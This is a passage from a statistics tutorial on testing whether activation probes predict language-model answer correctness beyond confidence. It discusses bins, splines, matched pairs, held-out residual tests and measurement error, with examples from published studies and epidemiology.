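| Second fifth | 0.06 | 0.52 |
| Middle fifth | 0.04 | 0.52 |
| Fourth fifth | 0.06 | 0.52 |
| Highest fifth | 0.33 | 0.6 |

The average imbalance is 0.17. Since the probe score rises by 0.8 for each standard deviation of confidence, we would expect right answers to score about 0.13 higher than wrong ones within the bins. If the observed difference is about that size, confidence alone could account for it. Reporting the imbalance alongside each bin's AUROC would let readers make this comparison.

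The check detects only differences that the measure records. If every answer in a bin has a stated confidence of exactly 95%, the measured imbalance there is zero by construction.

The second check is to repeat the analysis with more and more bins. A signal caused only by wide bins should shrink towards zero, whereas a real one should level off. The table compares the running example with a version in which the noise terms $E_1$ and $E_2$ correlate at 0.2, so the probe does carry some information beyond confidence.

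| Bins | Within-bin correlation, no signal beyond confidence | Within-bin correlation, true partial correlation of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.155 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.03 | 0.22 |

The result at five bins is hard to interpret alone, since even the real signal looks 60% larger than it is. The trend as the number of bins increases is much more informative. But a noisy measure of confidence can also make the result level off above zero, so levelling off doesn't prove there is a real signal.

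There is also a limit to how narrow the bins can be. In the running example with 20 bins and 2,000 items, the top bin has 100 answers, each with about a 0.5% chance of being wrong. The bin will probably contain no wrong answers, so its AUROC is undefined. Dropping such bins changes the question, because the remaining data exclude the answers the model is most confident about.

More bins don't always reduce bias in practice, either. Adelson and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets of 10,000 people and compared 5, 10 and 20 strata for 15 different propensity score models. Among the models that significantly reduced bias, five strata did best in 75% of cases. These models differed in which confounders they included, and finer strata can't remove bias from a confounder the researchers left out. The advice that carries over to probes is to check whether each bin contains enough items of both kinds,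 instead of assuming that the finest division is best.

### Bins in published studies

Binning provides much more evidence in some language model studies than in others. Three studies from 2026 differ in what they binned on and in whether they measured how much confounding remained within the bins.

In *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict errors on multiple-choice questions, using features that describe how a model's activations change from layer to layer. They tested nine models on five datasets and sorted the answers into bins by the probability of the chosen option. For each bin, they reported the AUROC of both the probe and that probability.

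The second AUROC measures how much information about correctness is left in the measured confidence within each bin. Outside the top bin, it was about 0.5 to 0.6, so binning had removed most of that information but not necessarily all of it. The probe did better than confidence in nearly all the bins, which is stronger evidence than the probe's AUROC being above 0.5. If the probe had only a noisy copy of the measured confidence, and accuracy rose steadily with confidence, the probe could not outperform confidence in any bin.

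However, accuracy did not always rise steadily with confidence. For one 72-billion-parameter model, the error rate spiked among the most confident answers on every dataset. The probe also received the option's probability as part of its input, multiplied by each of the other features, so it could have gained an advantage by learning that very high probabilities were less reliable than they looked. A fairer test would compare the probe with the best prediction possible from the probability alone. Eusebi and colleagues also tested a version of the probe without the probability. It beat the raw probability on 35 of the 45 combinations of model and dataset, but that comparison covers all the answers together, not each bin.

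They also matched pairs of answers whose probabilities differed by no more than 0.02, which leaves much less room for confounding than a wide bin. But each pair consisted of a wrong answer and a correct answer, both of which the probe had classified correctly. They averaged over the 100 pairs on which the probe's two predictions differed most. Because they chose pairs that the probe got right, this analysis can show which features the probe relies on, but not how well it works when confidence is equal.

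**Difficulty still varies when it is "held fixed".** *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) reverses the roles, so that confidence is the signal under test and question difficulty is the confounder. In one task, a model looks at two patches of visual noise and says which has the higher contrast. Its confidence is the gap between its scores for the two possible answers, and stimulus strength is the true difference in contrast. The paper tests whether confidence predicts correctness when stimulus strength is "held fixed".

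The main analysis does not hold stimulus strength quite fixed, because it sorts the images into four ranges of strength, and each range can contain both easier and harder images. If strength followed a bell curve, four bins would leave 14% of its variance within the bins, but the stimuli in this study did not follow one. The reported result for the contrast task is 53 standard errors from zero, but with 48,000 images, even a spurious correlation of 0.01 would be about two standard errors away. Kumaran and colleagues had generated many images at each exact level of strength, so they could have removed the remaining variation in strength by comparing images within a level.

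Other results in the study suggest that the coarse bins did not create the finding. On the contrast task, stimulus strength alone predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.864, and adding confidence raised this to 0.926. In another task, a model judged which of two cities had more people. The researchers first controlled for bins of the population ratio, then added the exact ratio. Across 100,000 comparisons, this changed the coefficient for confidence only from 0.1218 to 0.1214. Any binned analysis could easily include this check. But the small change is weaker evidence about other tasks, because the population ratio only weakly predicted the model's choices, so little confounding could remain within the bins.

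*On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) studied models that propose an answer several times before settling on it. The researchers computed a confidence direction by subtracting the average activations at proposals with low stated confidence from those at proposals with high stated confidence. Adding this direction to the activations made the models less likely to backtrack, and subtracting it made them more likely to.

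Position is the confounder here because confidence tends to rise as the model works. The direction might just distinguish late proposals from early ones. To test this, the researchers sorted the proposals into four bins (first, early half, late half and final) and built a second direction from equal numbers of high- and low-confidence proposals in each bin. Before matching, high-confidence proposals came 0.266 later on average than low-confidence ones, on a scale from 0 (the first proposal) to 1 (the final one). Matching cut this gap by 83%, to 0.046.

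Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining bias comes from inside the early and late halves. The other two bins can't contribute, because every first proposal is at position 0 and every final one is at position 1. Their control is persuasive because they report both the leftover imbalance and the leftover effect. The second direction kept 89% of the original effect on backtracking. If position had been responsible, and its influence were roughly proportional to the imbalance, the effect should have fallen to around 17% of its original size.

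The results for the three models suggest that position does not explain the effect. In one model, matching removed 92% of the imbalance, and 93% of the effect remained. In another, it removed 75% of the imbalance, and 87% of the effect remained. If position explained the effect, the first model should have lost more of it than the second, but it lost less.

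## Adjust for confidence without bins

Binning discards differences in confidence between answers in the same bin. A researcher with a continuous measure of confidence can use its exact values, either by fitting a curve for how the probe score and correctness change with confidence, or by comparing answers with almost equal confidence. This removes the confounding caused by wide bins, but not the confounding caused by an unreliable measure.

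### Straight lines and curves

The simplest adjustment is the partial correlation. It can be computed by fitting one straight line that predicts the probe score from confidence and another that predicts the label from confidence, then correlating the residuals, the parts that the lines fail to predict. In the running example, using the true $C$, both lines are $0.8C$ and the residuals are $0.6E_1$ and $0.6E_2$. These are unrelated noise, so the partial correlation is zero. *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2025) calls this use of residuals "partialling out" and builds more flexible methods on it.

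Partial correlation removes all the confounding only if straight lines describe both relationships. Suppose instead that the probe score and the label both rise slowly at low confidence and steeply at high confidence:

$$P = 0.75\,C + 0.3\,Q + 0.59\,E_1, \qquad L = 0.75\,C + 0.3\,Q + 0.59\,E_2, \qquad Q = \frac{C^2-1}{\sqrt{2}}$$

$Q$ is the curved part of the relationship, scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and is uncorrelated with $C$. The probe's correlation with the label is $0.75^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.65$. The probe still has no signal beyond confidence, but its partial correlation with the label, controlling for $C$, is $0.3^2/(1 - 0.75^2)$, or 0.21. With 2,000 items, this is about nine standard errors from zero.

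A spline solves this problem. It is a smooth curve made of short polynomial pieces joined end to end, so it can follow a bend that a straight line misses. The researcher fits one spline $f$ for the probe score and another, $g$, for the label:

$$P = f(C) + \varepsilon, \qquad L = g(C) + \xi$$

In the curved example, the residuals $\varepsilon$ and $\xi$ are again unrelated noise. A spline with too few pieces will miss sharp changes, such as the spike in errors that Eusebi and colleagues found among one model's most confident answers. One with too many will fit random noise. Researchers can choose the number of pieces by checking how well the spline predicts answers it was not fitted to.

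### Matching answers with nearly equal confidence

Matching avoids fitting a curve. The researcher sorts the answers by confidence and pairs the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on. Some pairs contain one right and one wrong answer. If the probe adds nothing to confidence, the right answer should have the higher probe score in about half of them. The test statistic is

$$T = \sum_k s_k$$

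where $s_k$ is +1 if the right answer in pair $k$ has the higher score, −1 if the wrong one does, and 0 if the scores are tied or both answers have the same label. Suppose 300 pairs are mixed and the right answer wins in 180 of them. Then $T$ is 180 − 120 = 60. Its standard deviation under chance is $\sqrt{300}$, or 17.3, so the result is 3.5 standard deviations from zero.

Chen, Hore and Barber (2026) analyse this design in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, which extends Kim and colleagues' paper of the same main title. Pairs are the narrowest possible bins. In the running example with 2,000 items, well under 0.1% of the variance of confidence remains within pairs, and the spurious correlation falls below 0.001, compared with 0.155 for five bins. Chen and colleagues prove that using pairs reduces the test's power to detect real signals by at most a constant factor if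 the distribution of scores and labels changes smoothly with confidence.

The researcher has to form the pairs from confidence alone, before looking at the probe scores or the labels. Eusebi and colleagues did not form their matched pairs this way.

If nearly every answer above 99% confidence is right, few of those answers can be matched with a wrong answer of similar confidence, so the result will mostly describe less confident answers. Answers matched only on highest token probability can also differ in entropy. Matching on several measures at once can reduce such differences, but it makes close pairs even rarer.

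### Comparing answers to the same question

You can also ask the model each question several times and compare its right and wrong answers to the same question, as Kirin did. This holds fixed everything about the question, including its difficulty and topic. Any measure of confidence taken at the end of the prompt is fixed too, because the prompt is identical each time. The answer's log-probability still varies between attempts, so a probe could succeed by tracking that.

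The probe has to read activations from the answer. Activations at the last token of the prompt are the same for every attempt at a question, so a probe that reads them gives all those attempts the same score and has a within-question AUROC of exactly 0.5.

Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, used this design on computer programs. They studied six diffusion language models, which generate text by repeatedly revising a partly masked sequence, and counted a program as correct if it passed its unit tests. The probe direction was the difference between two average activations:

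$$v = \bar h_{\text{pass}} - \bar h_{\text{fail}}$$

Miglani and colleagues scored each attempt by projecting its activations onto $v$. When they compared the probe with confidence, they subtracted each problem's average activation and kept all attempts at a problem in the same fold. They then computed the AUROC within each problem and averaged across problems.

On the diffusion model DiffuCoder-7B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.842, compared with 0.838 for token entropy. On Qwen2.5-Coder, which generates one token at a time, the probe had an AUROC of 0.677, compared with 0.703 for the log-probability of the program. Miglani and colleagues conclude that the probes offer no consistent advantage over confidence.

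The DiffuCoder result is based on little data. The model made five attempts at each of 120 problems, but only 19 problems had both passing and failing attempts. The researchers also picked the layer with the highest AUROC using the same scores they reported, which favours the probe. The probe's lead of 0.004 is therefore no evidence that it is better.

Keeping only mixed problems also excludes questions to which the model gives the same wrong answer every time. These questions are among the most useful for separating correctness from confidence, because the model is consistent but wrong.

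Miglani and colleagues also made small edits to programs, such as replacing "<" with "<=", and compared the edited versions that passed the tests with those that failed. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.670 on 392 edited programs from one benchmark and 0.692 on 334 from another. Broad differences in style can't explain this result, but confidence can, since a model may assign a lower probability to a program with the wrong operator.

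### Adding the probe to a confidence-only model

Comparing a probe's AUROC with that of confidence does not show whether the probe adds anything to confidence. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Detection Without Correction*, using 500 trivia questions and seven models of 117 million to 7 billion parameters. They measured confidence as the product of the token probabilities, adjusted for the length of the answer. They write that confidence had the higher AUROC in six models, by as much as 0.157, but the AUROCs they list show this in five, by 0.023 to 0.101. Those five were the models with at least 410 million parameters, and the probe was slightly ahead in the two smallest.

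Roy and colleagues reported each probe's best result across five token positions, which favoured the probe, but it still did worse than confidence in the larger models. This is good evidence that confidence was the better detector in those models. They did not test whether the probe would have improved a detector that already used confidence, and their result is little evidence either way.

A probe that predicts the label less well than confidence does can still add information. Suppose confidence correlates with the label at 0.5, the probe correlates with the label at 0.3, and confidence and the probe are uncorrelated. Confidence alone explains 25% of the variance in the label, and the two together explain 25% + 9% = 34%. A probe that beats the best possible prediction from measured confidence must add information to that measure, because a prediction from both can do at least as well as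 the probe alone.

The direct test is to predict correctness from confidence alone, then from confidence and the probe together. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt and colleagues set out a general version in 2021. If $B$ is the baseline and $h$ the activations, they measure

$$\text{Perf}([B; h]) - \text{Perf}([B; 0])$$

where Perf is performance on new items and the zeros fill the space that the activations would take. If performance is the average log-probability that the predictor gives to the true label, the difference estimates

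$$I_V(h \to L \mid B) = H_V(L \mid B) - H_V(L \mid B, h)$$

Here $V$ is the chosen family of predictors, such as all logistic regressions, and $H_V$ is the lowest average $-\log p(L)$ that any predictor in $V$ can reach.

The baseline was a word's identity, and the target was its part of speech. The model was ELMo, an early language model with two layers that process context. Subtracting the baseline's separate score from each layer's gave 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditioning on the baseline instead gave 0.22 and 0.20. Much of the apparent decline between the layers was a loss of information about the word itself, which the baseline already supplied.

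In the running example, the squared error in predicting $L$ from confidence is 0.36, and adding the probe doesn't change it. In the version where the true partial correlation is 0.2, adding the probe lowers the error by 4%, to 0.346. A partial correlation of 0.2 may be highly significant in a large sample and still improve predictions very little.

The test can wrongly suggest that a probe adds information beyond confidence if the confidence-only model is too simple. In the curved example above, adding the probe to a straight-line model of confidence also improves it by 4%, because the probe supplies the missing curve. Using a spline for confidence in both models prevents this. Overfitting can hide a real signal. If the second model receives all 2,048 entries of an activation vector, it may do worse on new questions than the confidence-only model. Giving it only the score of a probe trained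 on other questions reduces that risk.

### Removing confidence from both variables on held-out folds

The most flexible of these methods fits curves that predict the probe score and the label from confidence, then computes the residuals on separate data.

1. Train the probe on one set of questions and score the answers to another set.
2. Divide the second set into five folds, keeping all answers to the same question together.
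3. For each fold, use the other four to fit a curve $\hat f$ that predicts the probe score from confidence and a curve $\hat g$ that predicts correctness.
4. Subtract these predictions from the actual values in the remaining fold.
5. Multiply the two residuals for each answer, and test whether the products average zero.

The formulas for the last two steps are

$$R_i = \big(P_i - \hat f(C_i)\big)\big(L_i - \hat g(C_i)\big), \qquad T = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,\bar R}{\text{sd}(R)}$$

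*The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) introduces this statistic. If the probe adds no information beyond confidence and the curves are accurate enough, $T$ is approximately standard normal, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

Adjusting both the label and the probe score protects against errors in the fitted curves. Flexible methods often shrink their estimates towards zero to avoid fitting noise. Suppose that in the running example both fitted curves are $0.7C$ when the true curves are $0.8C$. Adjusting only the label leaves a spurious covariance of 0.64 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.08 with the probe score. Adjusting both leaves 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, because the two errors multiply.

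Fitting the curves on other folds, known as cross-fitting, deals with overfitting. In the extreme case, an overfitted curve passes through every label it was fitted to, so its residuals on those items are all zero and any real signal disappears. *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters* (2016) combined cross-fitting with formulas that are insensitive to small errors in the curves, and Ahrens and colleagues recommend the combination. Shah and Peters usually prefer to fit the curves on all the data, because predictions for held-out items tend to have larger errors, which can produce more false positives. The choice should matter little with one measure of confidence and a smooth spline, but it matters more with many control variables.

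The curves must also become more accurate as the sample grows. Shah and Peters require the product of the two mean squared errors to shrink faster than $1/n$. In the running example, suppose each curve is typically off by 0.1 and the errors coincide. With 2,000 items, this shifts $T$ by $\sqrt{2000} \times 0.01 / 0.36$, or about 1.2. With 20,000 items, the shift is about 3.9, which is enough to produce a false finding.

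Dividing by the standard deviation of the products avoids the excess false positives that the usual significance test for a partial correlation can give. Shah and Peters give an example equivalent to $P = C \cdot N_1$ and $L = C \cdot N_2$, where $N_1$ and $N_2$ are independent noise. The probe score and the label are unrelated at every level of confidence, but both vary more when confidence is extreme. The partial correlation varies between samples about 1.7 times as much as the usual test assumes, so a test meant to have a 5% false positive rate has a rate of about 26% in a large sample.

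$T$ can also miss a real signal. If high probe scores go with right answers when confidence is low and with wrong answers when it is high, the products may average to zero. Plotting $R_i$ against confidence would show this pattern.

The curve-fitting method can also change the conclusion. Ahrens and colleagues reanalysed a study of how pay affects the time it takes to fill jobs on an online platform, controlling for the text of the job descriptions. Their estimates differed substantially between reasonable machine learning methods. A researcher who controls for question text as well as confidence could face the same problem, and should report results from more than one method and more than one random division of the data into folds.

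### Why every test needs an assumption

The need for an assumption, already seen with shuffling labels within bins, applies to every test of this kind, as Shah and Peters proved. Suppose confidence is continuous, and a test gives false positives at most 5% of the time for every possible distribution in which the probe adds nothing to confidence. Then the test also detects a real signal at most 5% of the time, whatever the signal and however large the sample. In symbols, for a test $\psi$ with level $\alpha$,

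$$\sup_{D_0} \Pr_{D_0}(\psi \text{ rejects}) \le \alpha \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Pr_{D_1}(\psi \text{ rejects}) \le \alpha \ \text{ for every } D_1$$

where $D_0$ ranges over continuous distributions with no signal beyond confidence and $D_1$ over those with one.

The proof works by encoding each answer's probe score in the last digits of its confidence. For example, if an answer has a confidence of 0.83 and a probe score of 0.62, its confidence becomes 0.8300000062. The data barely change, but the probe score no longer adds anything to confidence, because the exact confidence already contains it. A test that finds a signal in the original data will also find one in the altered data, where there is none. A test that avoids such false positives therefore can't detect the real signal either.

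The theorem is no reason to reject every claim that a probe tracks one property beyond another, because nobody expects a model's accuracy to depend on the tenth decimal place of its confidence. But a reviewer can't demand a test free of assumptions, and shouldn't accept "we controlled for confidence" without knowing what the researcher assumed about how scores and accuracy vary with confidence. Ordinary tests of independence don't have this problem, since shuffling all the labels gives a valid test, and neither do tests that control for a measure with few possible values, such as agreement among ten samples.

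| Method | Main assumption | What a reviewer can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Partial correlation | Scores and labels follow straight lines in confidence | The same analysis with splines |
| Splines | No sudden jumps | Prediction error on new answers as the number of pieces grows |
| Matching | Scores or labels barely change between matched answers | The gaps in confidence within pairs, and the share of pairs that are mixed |
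| Same question | Confidence does not differ between right and wrong attempts | The within-question AUROC of the answer log-probability |
| Confidence with and without the probe | The confidence-only model can follow the true curve | A spline in both models |
| Residuals on held-out folds | The errors of the two curves have a small product | Results from several fitting methods and divisions into folds |

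### How much of a probe's signal is confidence

Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, measured how much of a probe's signal remained after controlling for confidence. The target was the loss on each token of ordinary text, $\ell = -\log p(\text{actual next token})$, which is high when the model gave that token little probability. The study therefore concerns how well models predict text, which is related to but different from how well they answer questions.

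Carmichael removed confidence from the target before training the probe. A linear regression predicted the loss from the highest token probability, $p_{\max}$, and from the length of the activation vector, $\lVert h \rVert$. The probe's label was whether the actual loss exceeded the prediction:

$$y = 1 \ \text{ if } \ \ell - (\beta_0 + \beta_1 p_{\max} + \beta_2 \lVert h \rVert) > 0, \quad \text{otherwise } 0$$

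If the regression predicts a loss of 1.0 and the actual loss is 1.6, the label is 1. Carmichael trained a linear probe on these labels and then calculated its partial correlation with the loss, again controlling for $p_{\max}$ and $\lVert h \rVert$. All the correlations use ranks instead of raw values. The table gives the results for the three models on which Carmichael compared different controls.

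| Controls | GPT-2 (124M) | Qwen 2.5 (7B) | Pythia (410M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.514 | 0.650 | 0.175 |
| Highest probability and vector length | 0.289 | 0.240 | 0.107 |
| Nonlinear control using the same two variables | 0.319 | 0.259 | 0.120 |
| Highest probability, vector length and entropy | 0.211 | 0.103 | 0.035 |

Across 14 models, the two standard controls (highest token probability and vector length) removed an average of 60.3% of the original correlation, ranging from 43.8% for GPT-2 to 75.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Almost all of the reduction came from controlling for the highest token probability. In GPT-2, adding vector length changed nothing.

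The nonlinear control used a small neural network to predict the loss from the same two variables. The correlation was slightly higher than with the linear control, so a curved relationship with the highest token probability does not explain the remaining signal.

Adding entropy to the controls explains more of the correlation, which makes sense because entropy is the expected loss under the model's own probabilities. If a model gives 0.7 to Canberra, 0.2 to Sydney and 0.1 to Melbourne, the expected loss is 1.16 bits. If it gives 0.7 to Canberra and 0.3 to Sydney, the highest probability is the same but the expected loss is only 0.88 bits. With entropy included, the controls removed 59% of the original correlation in GPT-2, 80% in Pythia and 84% in Qwen. The 14-model average of 60.3% was calculated without entropy as a control, so it probably understates how much of these probes' signal comes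 from confidence.

Carmichael then controlled for the two standard variables and the predictions of a small neural network trained to predict the loss from the model's final layer. The model calculates its output probabilities from this layer, so a good enough predictor trained on it could capture the highest probability, entropy and any other measure based on those probabilities. In GPT-2, adding this control reduced the partial correlation from 0.288 to 0.140. In Llama 3.1 8B, the remaining partial correlation was close to zero (−0.002).

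The 0.140 in GPT-2 is better evidence of a signal beyond confidence than the 0.289, but that figure depends on how well the network predicts the loss. The network had only 64 hidden units, and entropy depends on the probabilities of tens of thousands of tokens. Carmichael found that the result was stable with networks of up to 512 units on Qwen 2.5 7B. Adding entropy itself to the controls would have been a simple further check.

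The practical gain was small. Carmichael defined an error as a token with above-median loss, then flagged the 20% of tokens most likely to be errors according to the probe and, separately, according to confidence. In GPT-2, the errors that the probe caught and confidence missed made up 14.9% of all errors. A random ranking in place of the probe would have given 13.0%, because any two different rankings flag some different tokens.

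The design is also circular, since the same two variables define the target and serve as controls in the test. If these variables capture confidence poorly, some confidence remains in the target, the probe learns to predict it, and the test does not remove it. Carmichael ran six checks in response. Fitting the regression on separate documents changed the results for four models by at most 0.017. Simple activation statistics, untrained probes, and probes trained on shuffled labels did not predict the target. The same procedure also gave weak results on Llama 3.2 3B, and on Qwen 2.5 7B when the training text came from the web.

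These checks make it unlikely that the procedure creates a signal where none exists. But a probe that tracked entropy could pass all six, because none of them uses a new measure of confidence. The entropy and final-layer controls address the circularity more directly. Another researcher could avoid much of the problem by building the target with one measure of confidence and testing the probe with another, or by training the probe on the original label and adjusting for confidence only in the test.

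## When the measure of confidence is imperfect

Perfect adjustment for an imperfect measure of confidence still leaves confounding. In the running example, suppose the researcher can't observe confidence, $C$, and has only a noisy measure of it:

$$C^* = \sqrt{\rho}\,C + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,N$$

The reliability, $\rho$, is the share of the measure's variance that comes from confidence, and $N$ is standardised noise, unrelated to everything else. With a reliability of 0.63, the probe score and the label each correlate 0.8 × √0.63 = 0.635 with the measure. The partial correlation controlling for the measure is therefore

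$$\frac{0.64 - 0.635^2}{1 - 0.635^2} = 0.40$$

The correct value is zero. Splines, matching and residuals on held-out folds would also give about 0.40, because they all adjust for the same imperfect measure of confidence.

Researchers usually estimate reliability by measuring the same thing twice. If two equally reliable measurements have unrelated errors, they share only confidence, so their correlation is √ρ × √ρ = ρ, which is the reliability without any squaring.

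### Ice cream and swimming-pool deaths

Ice cream sales and swimming-pool deaths both rise in hot weather. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, simulated 120 days on which heat was the only link between the two. Sales and deaths correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced this to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, left a partial correlation of 0.33. In 92% of 10,000 simulations, controlling for the ratings left a spurious partial correlation.

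A reliability of 0.40 is fairly typical of a single questionnaire item in psychology. Westfall and Yarkoni also calculated false positive rates for other cases in which the confounder explains the whole association. In these cases, the usual test should give false positives 5% of the time.

| Sample size | Confounder's correlation with the predictor and with the outcome | False positives, reliability 0.4 | False positives, reliability 0.8 |
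|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.6 | 12% | 7% |
| 120 | 0.5 | 20% | 9% |
| 300 | 0.4 | 19% | 9% |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 48% | 16% |
| 30,000 | 0.2 | 76% | 25% |

The false positive rate mostly rises down the table even though the confounding gets weaker, because tests on larger samples can detect smaller leftover associations. As with wide bins, more data makes the estimate more precise without reducing its bias. Miles, Schwartz and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016), in *A Class of Semiparametric Tests of Treatment Effect*, found even higher rates in a simulation with 5,000 items and strong confounding. The standard regression test gave false positives 64% of the time when the confounder's reliability was 90%, and practically every time when it was 70%.

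Probing studies often have thousands of items and strong confounding. In the running example with 2,000 items, the measure of confidence would need a reliability of about 0.97 to bring the spurious correlation within two standard errors of zero.

Reporting effect sizes instead of significance tests doesn't avoid the problem. Westfall and Yarkoni give a case with strong confounding, reliabilities of 0.4 and a true partial correlation of 0.01. In samples of 100, the estimated partial correlation averaged 0.22, and 95% of the estimates fell between 0.02 and 0.40.

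### "Independent" effects in epidemiology

Epidemiologists often call a risk factor "independent" if it still predicts a disease after they adjust for other factors. Davey Smith and Phillips (1992), in *Confounding in epidemiological studies*, warned that many of these effects could come from poor measurement of the confounder. Their main example is stroke. Usual blood pressure over many years affects the risk, but studies often take a single reading, and readings vary from one occasion to the next. Long-term high blood pressure also tends to thicken the wall of the heart. A thickened heart therefore gives some information about usual blood pressure that the single reading lacks, and it can predict stroke after adjustment for the reading even if it has no effect of its own.

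The probe in the running example is like the thickened heart. It is only a second measure of confidence, with a reliability of 0.64, so it adds information about confidence that the first measure lacks.

A regression in which token probability and a probe score both predict correctness is weak evidence that they track different properties, because both can be significant predictors even if they are imperfect measures of the same variable. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated how often this would happen. If each measure has a reliability of 0.8, the underlying variable correlates 0.5 with the outcome and the sample has 300 people, both measures will be significant, each controlling for the other, more than 65% of the time.

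A plausible mechanism doesn't settle the matter either. Davey Smith and Phillips describe two research teams that reached opposite conclusions about whether oral contraceptives help or hinder the transmission of HIV, each with a highly plausible biological explanation. One could just as easily explain why a model might represent correctness separately from confidence, or why it might not.

The link between smoking and suicide is a harder case, because researchers still disagreed about it after many attempts at adjustment. In *Cigarettes and Suicide*, Miller, Hemenway and Rimm (2000) followed more than 50,000 male health professionals for eight years, during which 82 died by suicide. After adjustment for age, light smokers had 2.6 times the risk of men who had never smoked (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 7.5). *Independent Association of Chronic Smoking and Abstinence With Suicide* reports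 that controlling for confounders removed the association in some studies but not in others. Some researchers attributed the association to unmeasured common causes such as mental illness and alcoholism, while others pointed to possible physiological effects of smoking.

If the association between smoking and suicide remains after adjustment for mental health, a questionnaire may have measured mental health badly. If the association disappears, the reason may be over-adjustment, for example because smoking may worsen mental health. Leistikow (2003), in *Questionable premises, overadjustment, and a smoking/suicide association in younger adult men*, objected to one analysis on the grounds of over-adjustment. Probing researchers face both risks when they control for stated confidence, which is a noisy measure and may also be an effect of correctness.

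A small change after adjustment doesn't rule out a confounder either, because the confounder may be poorly measured. A common rule in epidemiology is to treat a variable as a confounder only if adjusting for it changes the estimate by at least 10%. Lee and Burstyn (2016), in *Identification of confounder in epidemiologic data contaminated by measurement error in covariates*, point out that a real confounder can fail this test if researchers measure it with error. In the running example, adjusting for a measure of confidence with a reliability of 0.1 would lower the correlation only from 0.64 to 0.62, even though confidence is responsible for the entire correlation.

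Adjusting for a noisy measure is usually better than not adjusting. Lee and Burstyn simulated a study of mercury and depression in which eating fish was the suspected confounder. About 80% of the adjusted analyses correctly found no association when the error variance was half the true variance of fish consumption (a reliability of 0.67).

### Noise and bins together

Sorting a noisy measure into bins loses information twice. The measure captures a share $\rho$ of the variance of confidence. If $S_K$ is the share of the measure's variance that $K$ bins capture, then the share of the confounder's variance that remains inside the bins is

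$$v = 1 - \rho\,S_K$$

If the measure follows a bell curve, five bins capture 89.7% of its variance. With a reliability of 0.63, they leave 1 − 0.63 × 0.897 = 43.5% of the variance of confidence. Continuous adjustment corresponds to $S_K = 1$ and leaves 37%. Replacing $v_K$ with $v$ in the earlier formula for the within-bin correlation gives these results for the running example.

| Reliability of the measure | Spurious correlation, continuous adjustment | Spurious correlation, five bins |
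|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.155 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| 0.8 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

Adjusting for a perfect measure in five bins leaves about as much confounding as adjusting continuously for a measure with a reliability of 0.9. At a reliability of 0.63, noise accounts for 37 of the 43.5 percentage points of leftover variance and binning for the rest, so replacing the bins with a spline would lower the spurious correlation only from 0.44 to 0.40.

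Noise in the confidence measure also makes adding more bins an unreliable check for residual confounding. With a reliability of 0.63, the within-bin correlation is 0.52 for two bins, 0.44 for five, 0.41 for ten and 0.40 for twenty. It levels off well above zero, as it would if the probe tracked something beyond confidence.

Two bins do worse here than twenty because coarse bins discard real differences along with the noise. Some researchers defend coarse bins by arguing that noisy data can't support fine distinctions, but Yu and colleagues list this among common misperceptions about control variables.

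### The critical reliability

If the reliability is unknown, the researcher can still calculate how low it would have to be for confidence to explain the whole result. Suppose confidence is the only link between the probe score and the label, so that $r_{PL} = r_{PC}\,r_{LC}$. Noise in the measure multiplies each correlation with confidence by $\sqrt{\rho}$, which gives

$$r_{PC^*}\,r_{LC^*} = \rho\,r_{PC}\,r_{LC} = \rho\,r_{PL}$$

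Solving for $\rho$ gives the critical reliability:

$$\rho_{\text{crit}} = \frac{r_{PC^*}\,r_{LC^*}}{r_{PL}}$$

When all three correlations are positive, confidence could explain the whole association if the measure's reliability is at or below this value. If reliability is higher, some positive association remains after adjusting for true confidence.

In the running example, the critical reliability is 0.403/0.64 = 0.63, which is the measure's actual reliability. In the version where the probe does carry extra information, with a true partial correlation of 0.2, the probe score and the label correlate at 0.712, so the critical reliability is 0.403/0.712 = 0.57. To distinguish the two versions, the researcher has to know whether the reliability is closer to 0.63 or 0.57. An estimate from 100 repeated items is too imprecise for this, because its standard error is about 0.06.

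If the reliability is known, the researcher can correct the partial correlation directly:

$$r_{PL\cdot C} = \frac{r_{PL} - r_{PC^*}r_{LC^*}/\rho}{\sqrt{(1-r_{PC^*}^2/\rho)(1-r_{LC^*}^2/\rho)}}$$

This gives 0 in the first version and 0.2 in the second. Without the correction, the partial correlations are 0.40 and 0.52.

Random noise in the probe score doesn't affect the critical reliability, because it shrinks $r_{PC^*}$ and $r_{PL}$ in the same proportion. Random noise in the label doesn't affect it either. Both kinds of noise make a real signal harder to detect, but only noise in the confounder creates a false signal.

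Sometimes confidence can't explain a probe's result, even allowing for as much random measurement error as the data permit. Suppose measured confidence correlates 0.7 with correctness and 0.2 with the probe score, and the probe score correlates 0.5 with correctness. The critical reliability is (0.7 × 0.2)/0.5 = 0.28. But if the reliability were 0.28, true confidence would have to correlate 0.7/√0.28 = 1.32 with correctness, which is impossible. Under this model, the reliability can't be below the square of the measure's correlation with any other variable, so here it must be at least 0.49, which is above the critical value.

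### How much of stated confidence does log-probability capture?

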